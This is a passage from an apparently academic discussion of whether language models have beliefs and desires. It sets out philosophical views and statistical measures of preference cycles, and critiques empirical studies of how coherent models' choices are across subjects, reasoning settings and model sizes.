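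The argument only modestly supports the claim that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the reply that the new names don't refer to anyone, in which case there is nothing for an intention to explain. But if the argument works, preference cycles are largely irrelevant. A model could intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre and still make cyclical choices between holidays. However, as in the example of the historian Lu, wildly inconsistent answers about Marion Starlight would leave us no reason to think the model meant Robespierre.

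In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain Cappelen and Dever's argument that we have a strong initial reason to believe chatbots answer questions, because we constantly and literally describe them as doing so. Answering a question makes sense only as part of a network of beliefs and intentions, so this is also a reason to attribute the whole network. But if answering a question requires desires, and a model's choices were so chaotic that we had to deny it any, we would have to reconsider whether it had answered anything.

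### States inside the network

Representationalism holds that a belief is an internal state that represents the world and plays the right causal role. On this view, researchers can look for beliefs inside the network instead of inferring them from a pattern of choices. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation, such as carrying information about the world and using it to produce behaviour.

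One of their examples is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Simple statistical predictors could identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers altered the activity so that it represented a different piece on a square, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. This suggests that the model represents the board and uses the representation, and researchers gathered the evidence without asking about the model's preferences.

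A representation must also have the right effects to count as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether internal states can count as beliefs if they don't guide behaviour stably across different prompts. Goldstein argues that an internal state is not a belief unless it guides fairly coherent action. If a model represented a road as flooded but planned routes along it whenever the user phrased the request politely, we would hesitate to say that it believed the road was flooded. A model could meet this demand for coherence and still have preference cycles. It might avoid the flooded road on every trip, yet choose the beach over the mountains, the mountains over the city, and the city over the beach.

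Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief. The state should be accurate, cohere with the model's other beliefs, take the same form across subjects and help produce the model's output. They say coherence isn't sufficient, because they expect many structures in a network to be approximately coherent. For example, a state that tracked what Wikipedia says would be about as coherent as one that tracked what is true.

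Earlier experiments by the same two philosophers illustrate the problem. Millière and Buckner report that predictors trained to recognize a model's representation of truth did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The predictors had apparently learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence. So it is hard to tell whether a model has beliefs even when we can inspect every number in the network, and this difficulty has nothing to do with preference cycles.

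### Why behaviour still matters

Researchers who look inside a model may still have to consider its behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal activity alone can't distinguish a belief from other states that resemble it.

One of these is acceptance, which means treating a claim as true for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. A lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. She reasons from the claim and avoids contradicting it, so acceptance could pass most tests for belief. We tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same when the stakes change, while acceptance depends on what the person is trying to do, so outside the trial the lawyer might refuse to lend her client money. Friedman and Duede think current methods of reading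 a model's internal activity are too coarse to make this distinction.

Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about fragmented belief. Some philosophers think a person's beliefs can differ between contexts, as when someone can't recall a fact in an exam but relies on it at home. To find such beliefs in a model, we would have to observe it in many contexts. Friedman and Duede suggest varying its training, standing instructions, prompt, available tools and earlier conversation.

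For an interpretationist, a model whose behaviour is wildly inconsistent has no beliefs or desires, because there is nothing for them to explain. For a representationalist who accepts Friedman and Duede's argument, the inconsistency is evidence about which internal states the model has. A representationalist can say that a paralysed person still has beliefs, but we would need some way other than observing behaviour to find out what they are.

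Variation in behaviour doesn't always count against a model having beliefs, however. Friedman and Duede describe a study in which models gave their views on subjects such as banning single-use plastics, then made related choices, such as whether to use disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted, as we would expect of a believer who had learned something. It would count more strongly against belief if the choices changed whenever someone reordered the options.

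Friedman and Duede think researchers can answer many practical questions from behaviour without deciding whether models have mental states, though they don't reject the study of internal activity. Their approach seems right for predicting when a model will be unreliable, but it doesn't help determine whether the model has desires that someone could frustrate.

### Matching a stereotype

According to dispositionalism, believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true. In Eric Schwitzgebel's version, ordinary people associate each belief with a stereotype, a loose cluster of things that someone with the belief would tend to do, think and feel. Someone who believes that her train leaves at six will say so if asked, set an alarm and be surprised to find the platform empty at half past five. A person can match the stereotype well, badly or partly, and when the match is partial,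 there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether she has the belief.

We can treat desire in a similar way. Friedman and Duede describe an account used by Cappelen and Dever that lists eight typical features of desire and requires only that a system have enough of them. For example, if you want something, you tend to do what you think will bring it about, take pleasure in the thought of it, believe that it is good and notice information that bears on it.

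A preference cycle mainly affects the tendency to act. A model that picks the beach over the mountains, the mountains over the city and the city over the beach has no steady tendency to choose a beach holiday, since whether it does depends on the alternative. It might still describe the beach as a good place to go and identify cheap seaside flights in a long list. It would then match part of the stereotype of wanting a beach holiday, and a dispositionalist could call it a borderline case of wanting one.

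The cycle counts only against desires about these three holidays, because we compare each desire with its own stereotype. A few cycles therefore matter less than they would to someone who judges a model's desires as a whole. But a model whose choices changed with every rewording would match neither the stereotype of wanting A more than B nor that of wanting B more than A, and if this happened on every subject, the model would match the stereotypes of very few desires. Other departures from the stereotype may also matter more than cycles. A model that never feels pleasure, for example, lacks one of the eight features even if its choices are perfectly transitive.

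### Incoherence as a fault

The distinction between the irrational person and the arational toaster allows for a system that is badly incoherent but still has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think some language models could be like this. Their argument depends on the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with merely imagining it.

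The states of a model that has only been pre-trained have the function of helping to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. The training text is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces them is working as it should, and there is no reason to require it to be coherent. If post-training then rewards truthful answers, the states can acquire the further function of being true. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the model is then required to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text selected for its truth, could have the same effect.

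They extend the argument to degrees of belief, using a theorem by James Joyce. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. A standard measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The model scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With a confidence of 0.5 in each claim, it would score 0.50 either way, which is more accurate. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of confidences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every case.

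No argument of this kind applies directly to preference cycles. Wanting the beach more than the mountains isn't true or false, so rewarding a model for truthfulness gives it no reason to have transitive preferences. Hofweber and colleagues leave desire for later work. A reason to require transitivity would probably have to come from another purpose, such as getting things done. For example, a model trained to repair software would fail at its job if it preferred repair B to A, C to B, and A to C, and kept replacing one with the next.

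Even for beliefs, it is hard to tell whether incoherence is a fault. When a model trained for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may be failing to be coherent, or it may have successfully learned from incoherent text. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues trained a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in the text. The researchers consider this result largely favourable to the idea that norms of rationality affect models, but a system that only copied its data would presumably show the same pattern. A model that was more coherent than its training text would be better evidence.

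There is also a limit to how much incoherence we can describe as a fault. People often break the rules of rationality, but Hofweber and colleagues say the rules still tend to push them in the right direction. If nothing in a model's behaviour responded to a contradiction, it would be hard to tell whether the model was irrational or whether the rules didn't apply to it at all.

### Desires before beliefs

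Preference cycles primarily challenge the claim that a model has desires. A model that chooses the beach over the mountains, the mountains over the city, and the city over the beach may still have accurate beliefs about how far away each one is, and everything it writes about the distances could reflect those beliefs. Conversely, a model could rank the three consistently while contradicting itself about the distances.

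Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a test for belief from the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that only something able to change its beliefs in response to strong counter-evidence can have beliefs. They reply that chatbots can pass because they adjust to information within a conversation, even though their networks stay fixed after training. These adjustments don't last beyond the conversation, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider them enough, since people forget things too. A model with many preference cycles could pass Helton's test as easily as one with none.

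It is harder to show that a model with cyclic preferences has desires by looking inside the network. Friedman and Duede report one set of conditions on which a desire must represent something, have causal powers, and dispose the system to act in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Suppose researchers found numbers inside the model that represented how good it takes each holiday to be. Numbers can't rank the holidays in a cycle, so if the model's choices formed one, the numbers would fail to control at least one choice. Occasional failures might be noise, but if the numbers rarely controlled the choices, they wouldn't meet the third condition.

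Doubts about whether a model has desires can still extend to its beliefs, because on one account a system with no desires has no beliefs either. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines desire and belief in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

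But on Stalnaker's account, having beliefs requires only some desires, not a complete and transitive ranking of everything. A model that reliably tried to give the user a correct answer would have a desire that could support many beliefs, even if its preferences among holidays, jobs and desserts were all cyclic. Preference cycles could undermine many of the model's desires, but they would threaten its beliefs only if they were so widespread that it had no stable goal left, not even that of answering correctly.

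### Consciousness

None of these positions by itself settles whether a language model is conscious. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that it is, and are sceptical of views on which it is. Neither an internal map of an Othello board nor a requirement to have consistent beliefs shows that a model experiences anything. Schwitzgebel's account comes closest to addressing consciousness, because his stereotypes include feelings such as surprise. But we would need to know whether a model has feelings to judge how well it matches a stereotype, so we couldn't use the match to find out.

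Preference cycles don't decide whether a model has mental states. A simple program can rank fifty cities without a cycle, and a person with a high fever may make cyclic choices while fully conscious.

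## Measures of how far incoherence spreads, and what each view predicts

Three of the four views depend on how common preference cycles are. The fourth holds that cycles don't decide whether a model has mental states, so it doesn't require counting them. There are several ways to measure how common cycles are, and they can give different results for the same choices.

Two hypothetical people, Cara and Dan, each choose between every pair of ten holidays, which makes 45 choices. The holidays are numbered from 1, the best, to 10, the worst. Cara picks the lower number every time, except that she picks 10 over 1. Dan picks the lower number except that he picks 3 over 1, 6 over 4 and 9 over 7. His preferences therefore form three separate circles. In the first, he prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, and the other two follow the same pattern with holidays 4 to 6 and 7 to 9.

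### Counting cycles and counting wrong answers

Ten options contain 120 triples, or groups of three. In a cyclic triple, each option beats exactly one of the others. In any other triple, one option beats both of the others. We can therefore work out the number of cyclic triples, T, from each option's number of wins:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

Here n is the number of options and sᵢ is how many others option i beats. The first term is the total number of triples, and the second is the number in which one option beats both others. Cara has 8 cyclic triples, one for each holiday between the best and the worst. For example, she picks holiday 10 over 1, 1 over 5, and 5 over 10. Dan has 3. Choosing by coin toss would produce 30 on average, because each triple has a one-in-four chance of being cyclic.

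With n options, the largest possible number of cyclic triples is n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even and n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd, so ten options can have at most 40. The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith used this maximum to measure how reliable a judge's comparisons are. Their coefficient is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the maximum. Cara scores 1 − 8/40 = 0.8 and Dan scores 0.925. A score of 0 means as many cyclic triples as possible, which is worse than random. Choices made by coin toss average 0.25 with ten options, but 0.75 with three and 0.06 with fifty, so scores from lists of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

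Another measure is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to remove every cycle. Cara would have to change one answer and Dan would have to change three. By this measure Dan is less coherent than Cara, although he has fewer than half as many cycles.

The two counts disagree because a wrong answer creates more cycles when the options are further apart. Reversing one choice between options k places apart in a ranking creates k − 1 cycles, so reversing a choice between neighbours creates none and just produces a different ranking. The number of cycles therefore gives more weight to mistakes between distant options, while the number of wrong answers treats all mistakes alike. How widespread the incoherence is depends on which count we use.

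Apesteguia and Ballester's *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* extends the second count to choices among more than two options. They look for the ranking under which the chooser passed over the fewest better options on average. Picking the worst of ten options counts as nine errors, and picking the second best counts as one. For forced choices between two options, this average is the share of answers that would have to change to fit the ranking.

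That share needs a baseline, because we pick the ranking after seeing the answers. With three options, answers chosen by coin toss match their best-fitting ranking 92 per cent of the time on average. The best ranking is also hard to find for long lists. A computer can try all 3.6 million rankings of ten options, but not the roughly 3 × 10⁶⁴ rankings of fifty.

### What a cycle would cost

Economists often measure inconsistency in money. Suppose holiday 1 is worth $10 to Cara, holiday 2 is worth $9, and so on down to $1 for holiday 10, and that she will pay the full difference for a better holiday. She picks holiday 10 over holiday 1, so a dealer can get her to swap 1 for 10 without paying her anything. He can then sell her holiday 5 for holiday 10 plus $5, and holiday 1 for holiday 5 plus $4. She then has holiday 1 again but is $9 poorer. If Dan values the holidays the same way, each of his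 cycles costs him $2.

| Measure | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest answers to change | 1 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Cyclic triples | 8 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient | 0.8 | 0.925 |
| Cost of going round once | $9 | $6 for all three cycles |

For real shoppers, economists can calculate the cost of incoherence from prices. Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and a shopper buys two coffees and one tea for $5, although one coffee and two teas would have cost $4. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys one coffee and two teas for $5, although her first basket would now cost $4. Each purchase reveals a preference for the basket she bought over the cheaper one, so her choices form a cycle. A trader who bought the cheaper basket each week would pay $8 in total for the same goods she bought for $10. The money pump index is this $2 profit divided by her $10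 of spending, or 20 per cent.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 American households. Incoherence was widespread but mild. Of the households, 396 had at least one cycle, but the cost was typically about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 a month. The researchers couldn't rule out that errors in the recorded prices had caused the cycles.

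An older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, measures how much we would have to shrink the shopper's budgets to remove the cycles. It gives the same 20 per cent in the coffee example, but the budgets only have to shrink enough to break each cycle at its weakest point. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases that looks negligible on Afriat's index, although a money pump could extract nearly everything the shopper spends.

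In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using such measures to evaluate and train language models. He notes that in an earlier study GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on Afriat's index, where 1 is normally a perfect score. But that study offered only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and Andrews thinks richer choices might reveal more failures. He also points out that Afriat's index can equal 1 even when a cycle exists, and that the money pump index can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

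Measures of how much a model would give up to change an outcome come closest to capturing how serious a cycle is, but most experiments on language models don't collect that information. If a model chooses which of two people a runaway car hits, its answer doesn't show how much it would give up to reverse the choice.

### Forecasting unseen choices

Predicting held-out choices is a stricter test than fitting known ones, which is why Mazeika and colleagues checked their utilities that way. But even a perfectly coherent chooser can score well below 100 per cent on this test if the list is short. Suppose Dan's sister chooses between pairs of ten numbered holidays and always picks the lower number, and we hide her choice between holidays 4 and 5. She picks both over holidays 6 to 10 and neither over holidays 1 to 3, so we can't tell from her other answers which of the two she prefers. Nine of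 the 45 pairs are neighbours like these. If we hide a fifth of the pairs at a time until we have hidden each pair once, we will predict only about 90 per cent of her choices correctly. With fifty holidays, we would predict about 98 per cent.

Repeating each question shows how often someone picks each option, which helps predict their other choices. If someone picks holiday 4 over holiday 6 in 80 per cent of trials, and 5 over 6 in only 60 per cent, we can guess that they prefer 4 to 5. Chawla and colleagues therefore forecast choice probabilities and score each forecast by its squared error. If a model picks A 60 per cent of the time, a forecast of 95 per cent gets the favourite right but has a squared error of 0.35², or about 0.12. A measure that checks only the favourite would miss that error.

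A high score also means more if researchers hide all the choices that involve certain options, or a whole subject, instead of hiding pairs of familiar options.

### Choosers whose answers vary

When a model gives different answers to the same question, transitivity has to be defined in terms of choice probabilities. Suppose the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that it also choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that it choose A over C with a probability at least as high as the larger of the other two.

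Suppose A beats B 80 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time. If A beats C 90 per cent of the time, both conditions hold. If A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, the majority choices still form a ranking, but the strong condition, which requires at least 80 per cent, fails by 20 percentage points. If A beats C 30 per cent of the time, both conditions fail and the majority choices form a cycle.

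The strong condition follows if each option has one utility and the chooser adds the same kind of random noise to every option, as in the Bradley–Terry model. It can fail if some options are noisier than others, which the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows. In the earlier example, a model chooses between $5,000, a kayak and a mug, with mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1. If the mug's σ is 3 instead of 0.6, the model chooses the money over the kayak 84 per cent of the time and the kayak over the mug 63 per cent of the time, but the money over the mug only 74 per cent of the time. This violates the strong condition even though the average utilities form a single ranking, so a violation is evidence against the same kind of noise on every option, but not against every model with one ranking.

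Chawla and colleagues measure the average size of such failures, then subtract the amount that a chooser with one utility per option would produce by chance. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, exceeded that baseline by about 0.09 per triple in its moral choices. Qwen 3.6 35B exceeded it by only 0.0002 in questions about city populations. Both results were statistically significant, so we can't judge how much incoherence there is from significance alone.

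A third option is to require firm preferences. Wasson and colleagues tested whether each model followed one ranking on every pair at least half the time, and then at least nine-tenths of the time. Of their 60 sets of moral choices, 36 passed the first test but only 8 passed the second. DeepSeek passed the first in 9 of its 12 sets and the second in none, so its choices usually fit a single ranking, but only weakly.

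### What the measures hide

Researchers can make almost anyone look coherent or incoherent through the options they offer. Someone who is indifferent between holidays except for their price will rarely make cyclic choices when one costs $100 and another $5,000. The same person may produce close to 30 cyclic triples if she values all ten holidays nearly equally. Someone who is indifferent among all ten and tosses a coin for each choice will also produce about 30, even though her attitude to the holidays is consistent.

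Near-ties are also a problem when we look for cycles in majority preferences, because a 51 per cent majority counts as much as a 99 per cent one. A cycle of weak majorities might disappear if we repeated the questions. Reporting the margins along with the cycles would help readers spot these cases.

Refusals can remove cycles from the data. All eight of Cara's cycles include her choice of holiday 10 over holiday 1, so if she declined to answer that question and we dropped it, she would have no cycles left. Chawla and colleagues, for example, discarded answers that didn't name one of the two options. A coherence score should therefore be reported with the number of refusals and which pairs were refused.

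Averaging over prompts can create cycles as well as hide them. If three wordings of a question lead a model to rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, each ranking is coherent, but the average choices favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a Condorcet cycle. Wasson and colleagues found the opposite problem with pooled answers. Andrews suggests giving a model one role, such as a retirement planner, for each batch of questions, and testing its consistency within that role. But he would count it as a failure if rewording a question changed the answer.

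A model can also be coherent within each test but rank the options differently from one test to the next, like the hypothetical model that draws a new ranking for each conversation. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement between rounds of questions with Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two rankings of ten options disagree about one of the 45 pairs, τ is (44 − 1)/45, or about 0.96.

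The researchers asked three small models to decide which homeless households should get housing first and which emergency patients were most urgent. Llama had the fewest cycles in all four datasets. Qwen had the most cycles in three of them, but its rankings agreed best from one round to the next, so a single coherence score would have hidden the difference between the two measures.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as they added people to the lists. They contrast this with a simple model of one noisy ranking with evenly spaced options. In that model, the share falls towards zero as lists grow, because longer lists contain more pairs that are far apart and easy to order. But the researchers made their shorter lists by sampling people at random from the full ones, and a random sample has on average the same share of cyclic triples as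 the full list, whatever produced the choices. The flat share therefore isn't evidence against a single noisy ranking.

### What the four views predict

The table gives the results to expect if each view is right. Some entries are inferences, since the views' defenders haven't made a prediction about every comparison.

| Comparison | Incoherence is built in | Preferences are mostly coherent | Coherence belongs to a conversation or character | Cycles don't decide the matter |
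|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking or several | Several rankings forecast choices better | One ranking forecasts about as well | Several for the model, but one for each conversation or character | Either result |
| Separate questions or one conversation | Cycles between separate questions, which one conversation can remove | Few cycles in either case | Fewer cycles in one conversation, or few in both if the same character answers | Either result |
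| Reasoning on or off | Cycles remain between separate questions | Some improvement, mainly in weaker models | Improvement if later answers can draw on the reasoning, or if reasoning keeps the character steady | Either result |
| One subject or many | Cycles wherever training texts disagree enough | One utility function covers many subjects | The same ranking across subjects until the conversation or character changes | Either result |

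If cycles become rarer when we put the questions in one conversation, that supports the conversation view, but Goldstein also allows for this result. It would count more against the view that preferences are mostly coherent, because that view predicts few cycles to begin with.

The comparison should use the same model with and without reasoning, as *Incoherent Values?* did with three sizes of GPT-5.4. Otherwise a difference in capability might look like an effect of reasoning. Even in the same model, reasoning could reduce cycles either by helping the model understand the options or by leading it to consult a rule that may be unrelated to its preferences.

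Comparisons across subjects are the hardest test of the second view. A model could have a perfectly coherent ranking of cities and another of medical treatments, yet trade money against health differently every time a question mentioned both. *Incoherent Values?* also varies the strength of one feature of an option to see whether the model's choices change in the right direction, which a fixed list of options can't show.

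### A contest between three explanations

The most informative experiment would fit three explanations to the same choices and compare how well they forecast new ones. The first gives each option a utility u and adds noise. In the Bradley–Terry version,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)),

so equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows.

The second explanation uses a mixture of rankings. Each component has its own utilities and its own probability of being used:

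P(A over B) = π₁P₁(A over B) + π₂P₂(A over B) + …,

where π₁ is how often the model uses the first component and P₁ is the choice probability under that component. Chawla and colleagues allow up to five components and give each one a chance of answering at random. With ten options, this mixture has 54 adjustable numbers to explain 45 choice probabilities, so a close fit would mean very little. With fifty options it has 254 for 1,225, which is more reasonable, but the comparison still has to use choices that the researchers held back.

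The third explanation predicts choices from features of the text, such as the order of the options, their labels, and how often an option is praised in the training data, without attributing wants to the model. It can use only information available before anyone asks the question, so it can't use the token probabilities for that question.

Chawla and colleagues have made part of this comparison by testing the first two explanations on unseen pairs. But the pairs came from the same lists of fifty options that the researchers used for fitting, so they did not test either explanation on a new subject.

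A utility for "two weeks in Lisbon" can't be used to predict a choice between hospitals. To predict choices on new subjects, the first explanation would need utilities for general features, such as money saved, pain avoided or lives protected. Researchers could estimate these from choices about holidays and jobs, then use them to predict choices about medicine. The mixture would need several sets of these utilities, and each set would have to carry over to medicine. The text-based explanation would have to use the same rules about order, labels and praise on every subject.

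If one set of utilities did better than the mixture across many subjects, that would support the view that preferences are mostly coherent. If the mixture did better, there would be two possibilities, because a model could change rankings with every answer or keep one throughout a conversation. Suppose it uses the ranking ABC half the time and CBA the other half. If it draws a new ranking for each answer, it will pick A over B and B over C in 25 per cent of conversations. If it keeps the same ranking throughout, it will do so in 50 per cent. The 50 per cent result would favour conversation-level agents, while the 25 per cent result would be closer to what Goldstein describes.

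If the text-based explanation predicted much better than the desire-based one, that would be the worst result for attributing desires to the model. It would also give Goldstein the account he needs of where token probabilities come from. If it predicted only slightly better, the result would be harder to interpret, because a long list of facts about wording might be far less useful than "it cares most about saving lives."

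Suppose the text-based explanation predicts 84 per cent of choices on new subjects and a single utility function predicts 80 per cent. Goldstein's version of interpretationism requires beliefs and desires to explain behaviour better than the alternatives, so on that version the model probably has no desires. Lederman and Mahowald require only a good explanation and also consider how easy it is to use, so they could accept the utility function. Repeating the experiment would make the two percentages more precise, but it wouldn't settle how good an explanation has to be.

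## How incoherence varies across subjects and kinds of choice

Anyone who would choose ten minutes of happiness for a person over saving an alligator should also choose greater happiness for that person over saving the alligator. *Incoherent Values?* tested whether language models choose this way. The models nearly always identified the better of two degrees of happiness. But when the alternative was something else, such as saving the alligator, in many cases they picked the greater happiness less often than the lesser one.

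### Seven degrees of happiness

The researchers started with the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and kept those with a feature that could be stronger or weaker. They dropped outcomes like "You receive $50", which vary only in amount, and outcomes like the abolition of the US Electoral College, which either happen or don't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each remaining outcome. *Incoherent Values?* gives the example "A human is happy for ten minutes", which is step 4 of seven. At step 1 the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and at step 7 they are happier than they have ever been.

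OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked the resulting 146 sets of seven steps, which the researchers call ladders. They kept a ladder if GPT-5.5 could put its steps in the intended order, chose the better of two steps at least 95 per cent of the time, and didn't find strong evidence that other features were changing too. One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The third check was lenient. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed it, but the researchers counted another 115 with inconclusive results as passing.

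Each model then chose between each step and each of 30 fixed comparison outcomes, 20 times per pair, with each option shown first in half the trials. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, and each model has 3,000 such curves. A coherent model's curve should never fall as the steps get better.

A fall in a curve produces a cycle in the model's majority choices only if it crosses 50 per cent. The model might then prefer step 4 to step 3, step 3 to the alligator, and the alligator to step 4. But if the model prefers step 4 to step 3, and chooses step 3 over the alligator 90 per cent of the time and step 4 over the alligator 70 per cent of the time, its majority choices still form a ranking, with step 4 first and the alligator last. This pattern violates strong stochastic transitivity but not weak stochastic transitivity. Counting the curves that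 fall therefore overstates the number of cycles.

### A strong trend with local failures

When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. Yet only 59.5 per cent of the curves against a fixed comparison never fell. The scores ranged from 10.1 per cent for GLM-4.5 Base, which has had no post-training, to 80.1 per cent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. (Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it.)

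A curve fails if it falls at any one of six places, so an average score of 59.5 per cent doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the choices were incoherent. If a fall were equally likely at each place and independent of falls elsewhere, a chance of about 8 per cent at each place would produce that score.

Two less strict measures also suggest that the models' preferences are mostly orderly. The researchers fitted each set of seven win rates with the closest curve that never changes direction, and these curves accounted for 93 per cent of the variation on average. This measure also counts steadily falling curves as a good fit. The researchers then predicted held-out choices from the step and the comparison outcome. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't, the predicted probability of choosing it was higher for the first trial 91.8 per cent of the time.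 This dropped to 66.4 per cent when the step labels were shuffled. So knowing how good an outcome is clearly helps to predict whether a model will choose it, even though the model's choices don't respect every step.

The base model's score is harder to interpret. The GLM-4.5 model with post-training scored 79.5 per cent without reasoning, and *Incoherent Values?* treats the contrast with the base model as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many characters and that post-training selects among them. But the researchers scored the base model using its token probabilities and the other models by counting their answers. Two counts of 20 out of 20 are a tie, which passes, whereas a probability of 0.998 followed by 0.997 is a fall. This difference in scoring could explain part of the gap. The paper also says that the base model's trend runs strongly in the wrong direction,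 but this is hard to reconcile with its own test, which found a significant upward trend in 87.4 per cent of that model's curves.

### How a consistent chooser could fail

Suppose a chooser is indifferent between the alligator and two neighbouring degrees of happiness, and decides each trial by coin toss. With 20 independent trials at each step, the second win rate will be lower than the first about 44 per cent of the time. Even if the true rate is 95 per cent at both steps, the second will be lower about 34 per cent of the time. Although nothing is wrong with their preferences, someone who was indifferent at all seven steps would produce a curve with at least one fall in all but about one of every 560 attempts.

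The researchers avoided most of this noise by running every trial at temperature zero, so random sampling can't explain most of the falls. Ten repeats of the same prompt should give almost the same answer each time, which means the 20 trials amount to little more than two, one for each order of the options. Most win rates should therefore be close to 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Random answers can't explain most of the passes either, because a model that picked an answer at random for each order and then repeated it would pass about 3 per cent of the time.

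Near-ties still matter at temperature zero. If a model gives the happiness option a probability of 0.52 at step 3 and 0.49 at step 4, greedy selection turns this tiny drop into a complete reversal. The order of the options can also lower the win rate. If the model picks the happiness option in both orders at step 3, but picks whichever option comes first at step 4, the happiness option's win rate drops from 100 to 50 per cent.

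Goldstein's explanation of preference cycles doesn't easily account for the falls. If every ranking a model draws on puts step 4 above step 3, then any ranking that puts step 3 above the alligator also puts step 4 above the alligator. Step 4 should therefore beat the alligator at least as often as step 3 does, however probable each ranking is. Models sometimes get the order of two steps wrong, so a fixed mixture of rankings, like the one Chawla and colleagues propose, could produce small falls in probability. A large fall would suggest that the mixture changes with the question. *Incoherent Values?* raises a similar possibility, that each comparison triggers its own response to how the options are framed. In Goldstein's terms, the model's token probabilities would then lack semantic coherence.

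The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that chose the alligator over every degree of happiness would pass on that comparison. This may inflate the score of Opus 4.6, whose average curves are notably flat. With reasoning on, 80.1 per cent of its curves never fell, but only 58.0 per cent had a significant upward trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without one. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed nearly the opposite pattern, with a significant trend in 86.1 per cent of its curves but only 25.3 per cent that never fell.

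A flat curve can be perfectly coherent. For example, some people would save a species from extinction rather than give anyone ten minutes of happiness, no matter how intense the happiness was. But any chooser looks more coherent in lopsided comparisons like this one than in close ones.

### Reasoning and size

The table compares the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

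| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a significant upward trend, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

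Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models considerably, and the smallest gained the most. Nano with reasoning did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 without it. But Opus 4.6 and Nemotron gained only a few points, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse. Most of the evidence that reasoning makes models more coherent therefore comes from the GPT-5.4 family.

Some of the improvement may also come from flatter curves. In all six models, fewer curves had a significant upward trend when reasoning was on. A model that reasons its way to a rule such as "saving a life matters more than anyone's mood" will apply it at every step, so its curve will never fall. That gain in consistency would be real, but it would be weaker evidence that the model tracks how good each step is. But held-out choices also became easier to predict in all three GPT-5.4 models, by 8.9 percentage points for Nano and by 2 to 2.5 for the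 others, which suggests that reasoning did more than flatten the curves.

Two features of the set-up complicate the comparison. The prompt for reasoning models told them to take their time, so the wording changed along with the reasoning setting. The GPT-5.4 models also had an output cap of 150 to 200 tokens when reasoning was on, compared with 3,000 for the other reasoning models. If the cap included reasoning tokens, it may have cut some answers short, and the analysis excludes unreadable answers.

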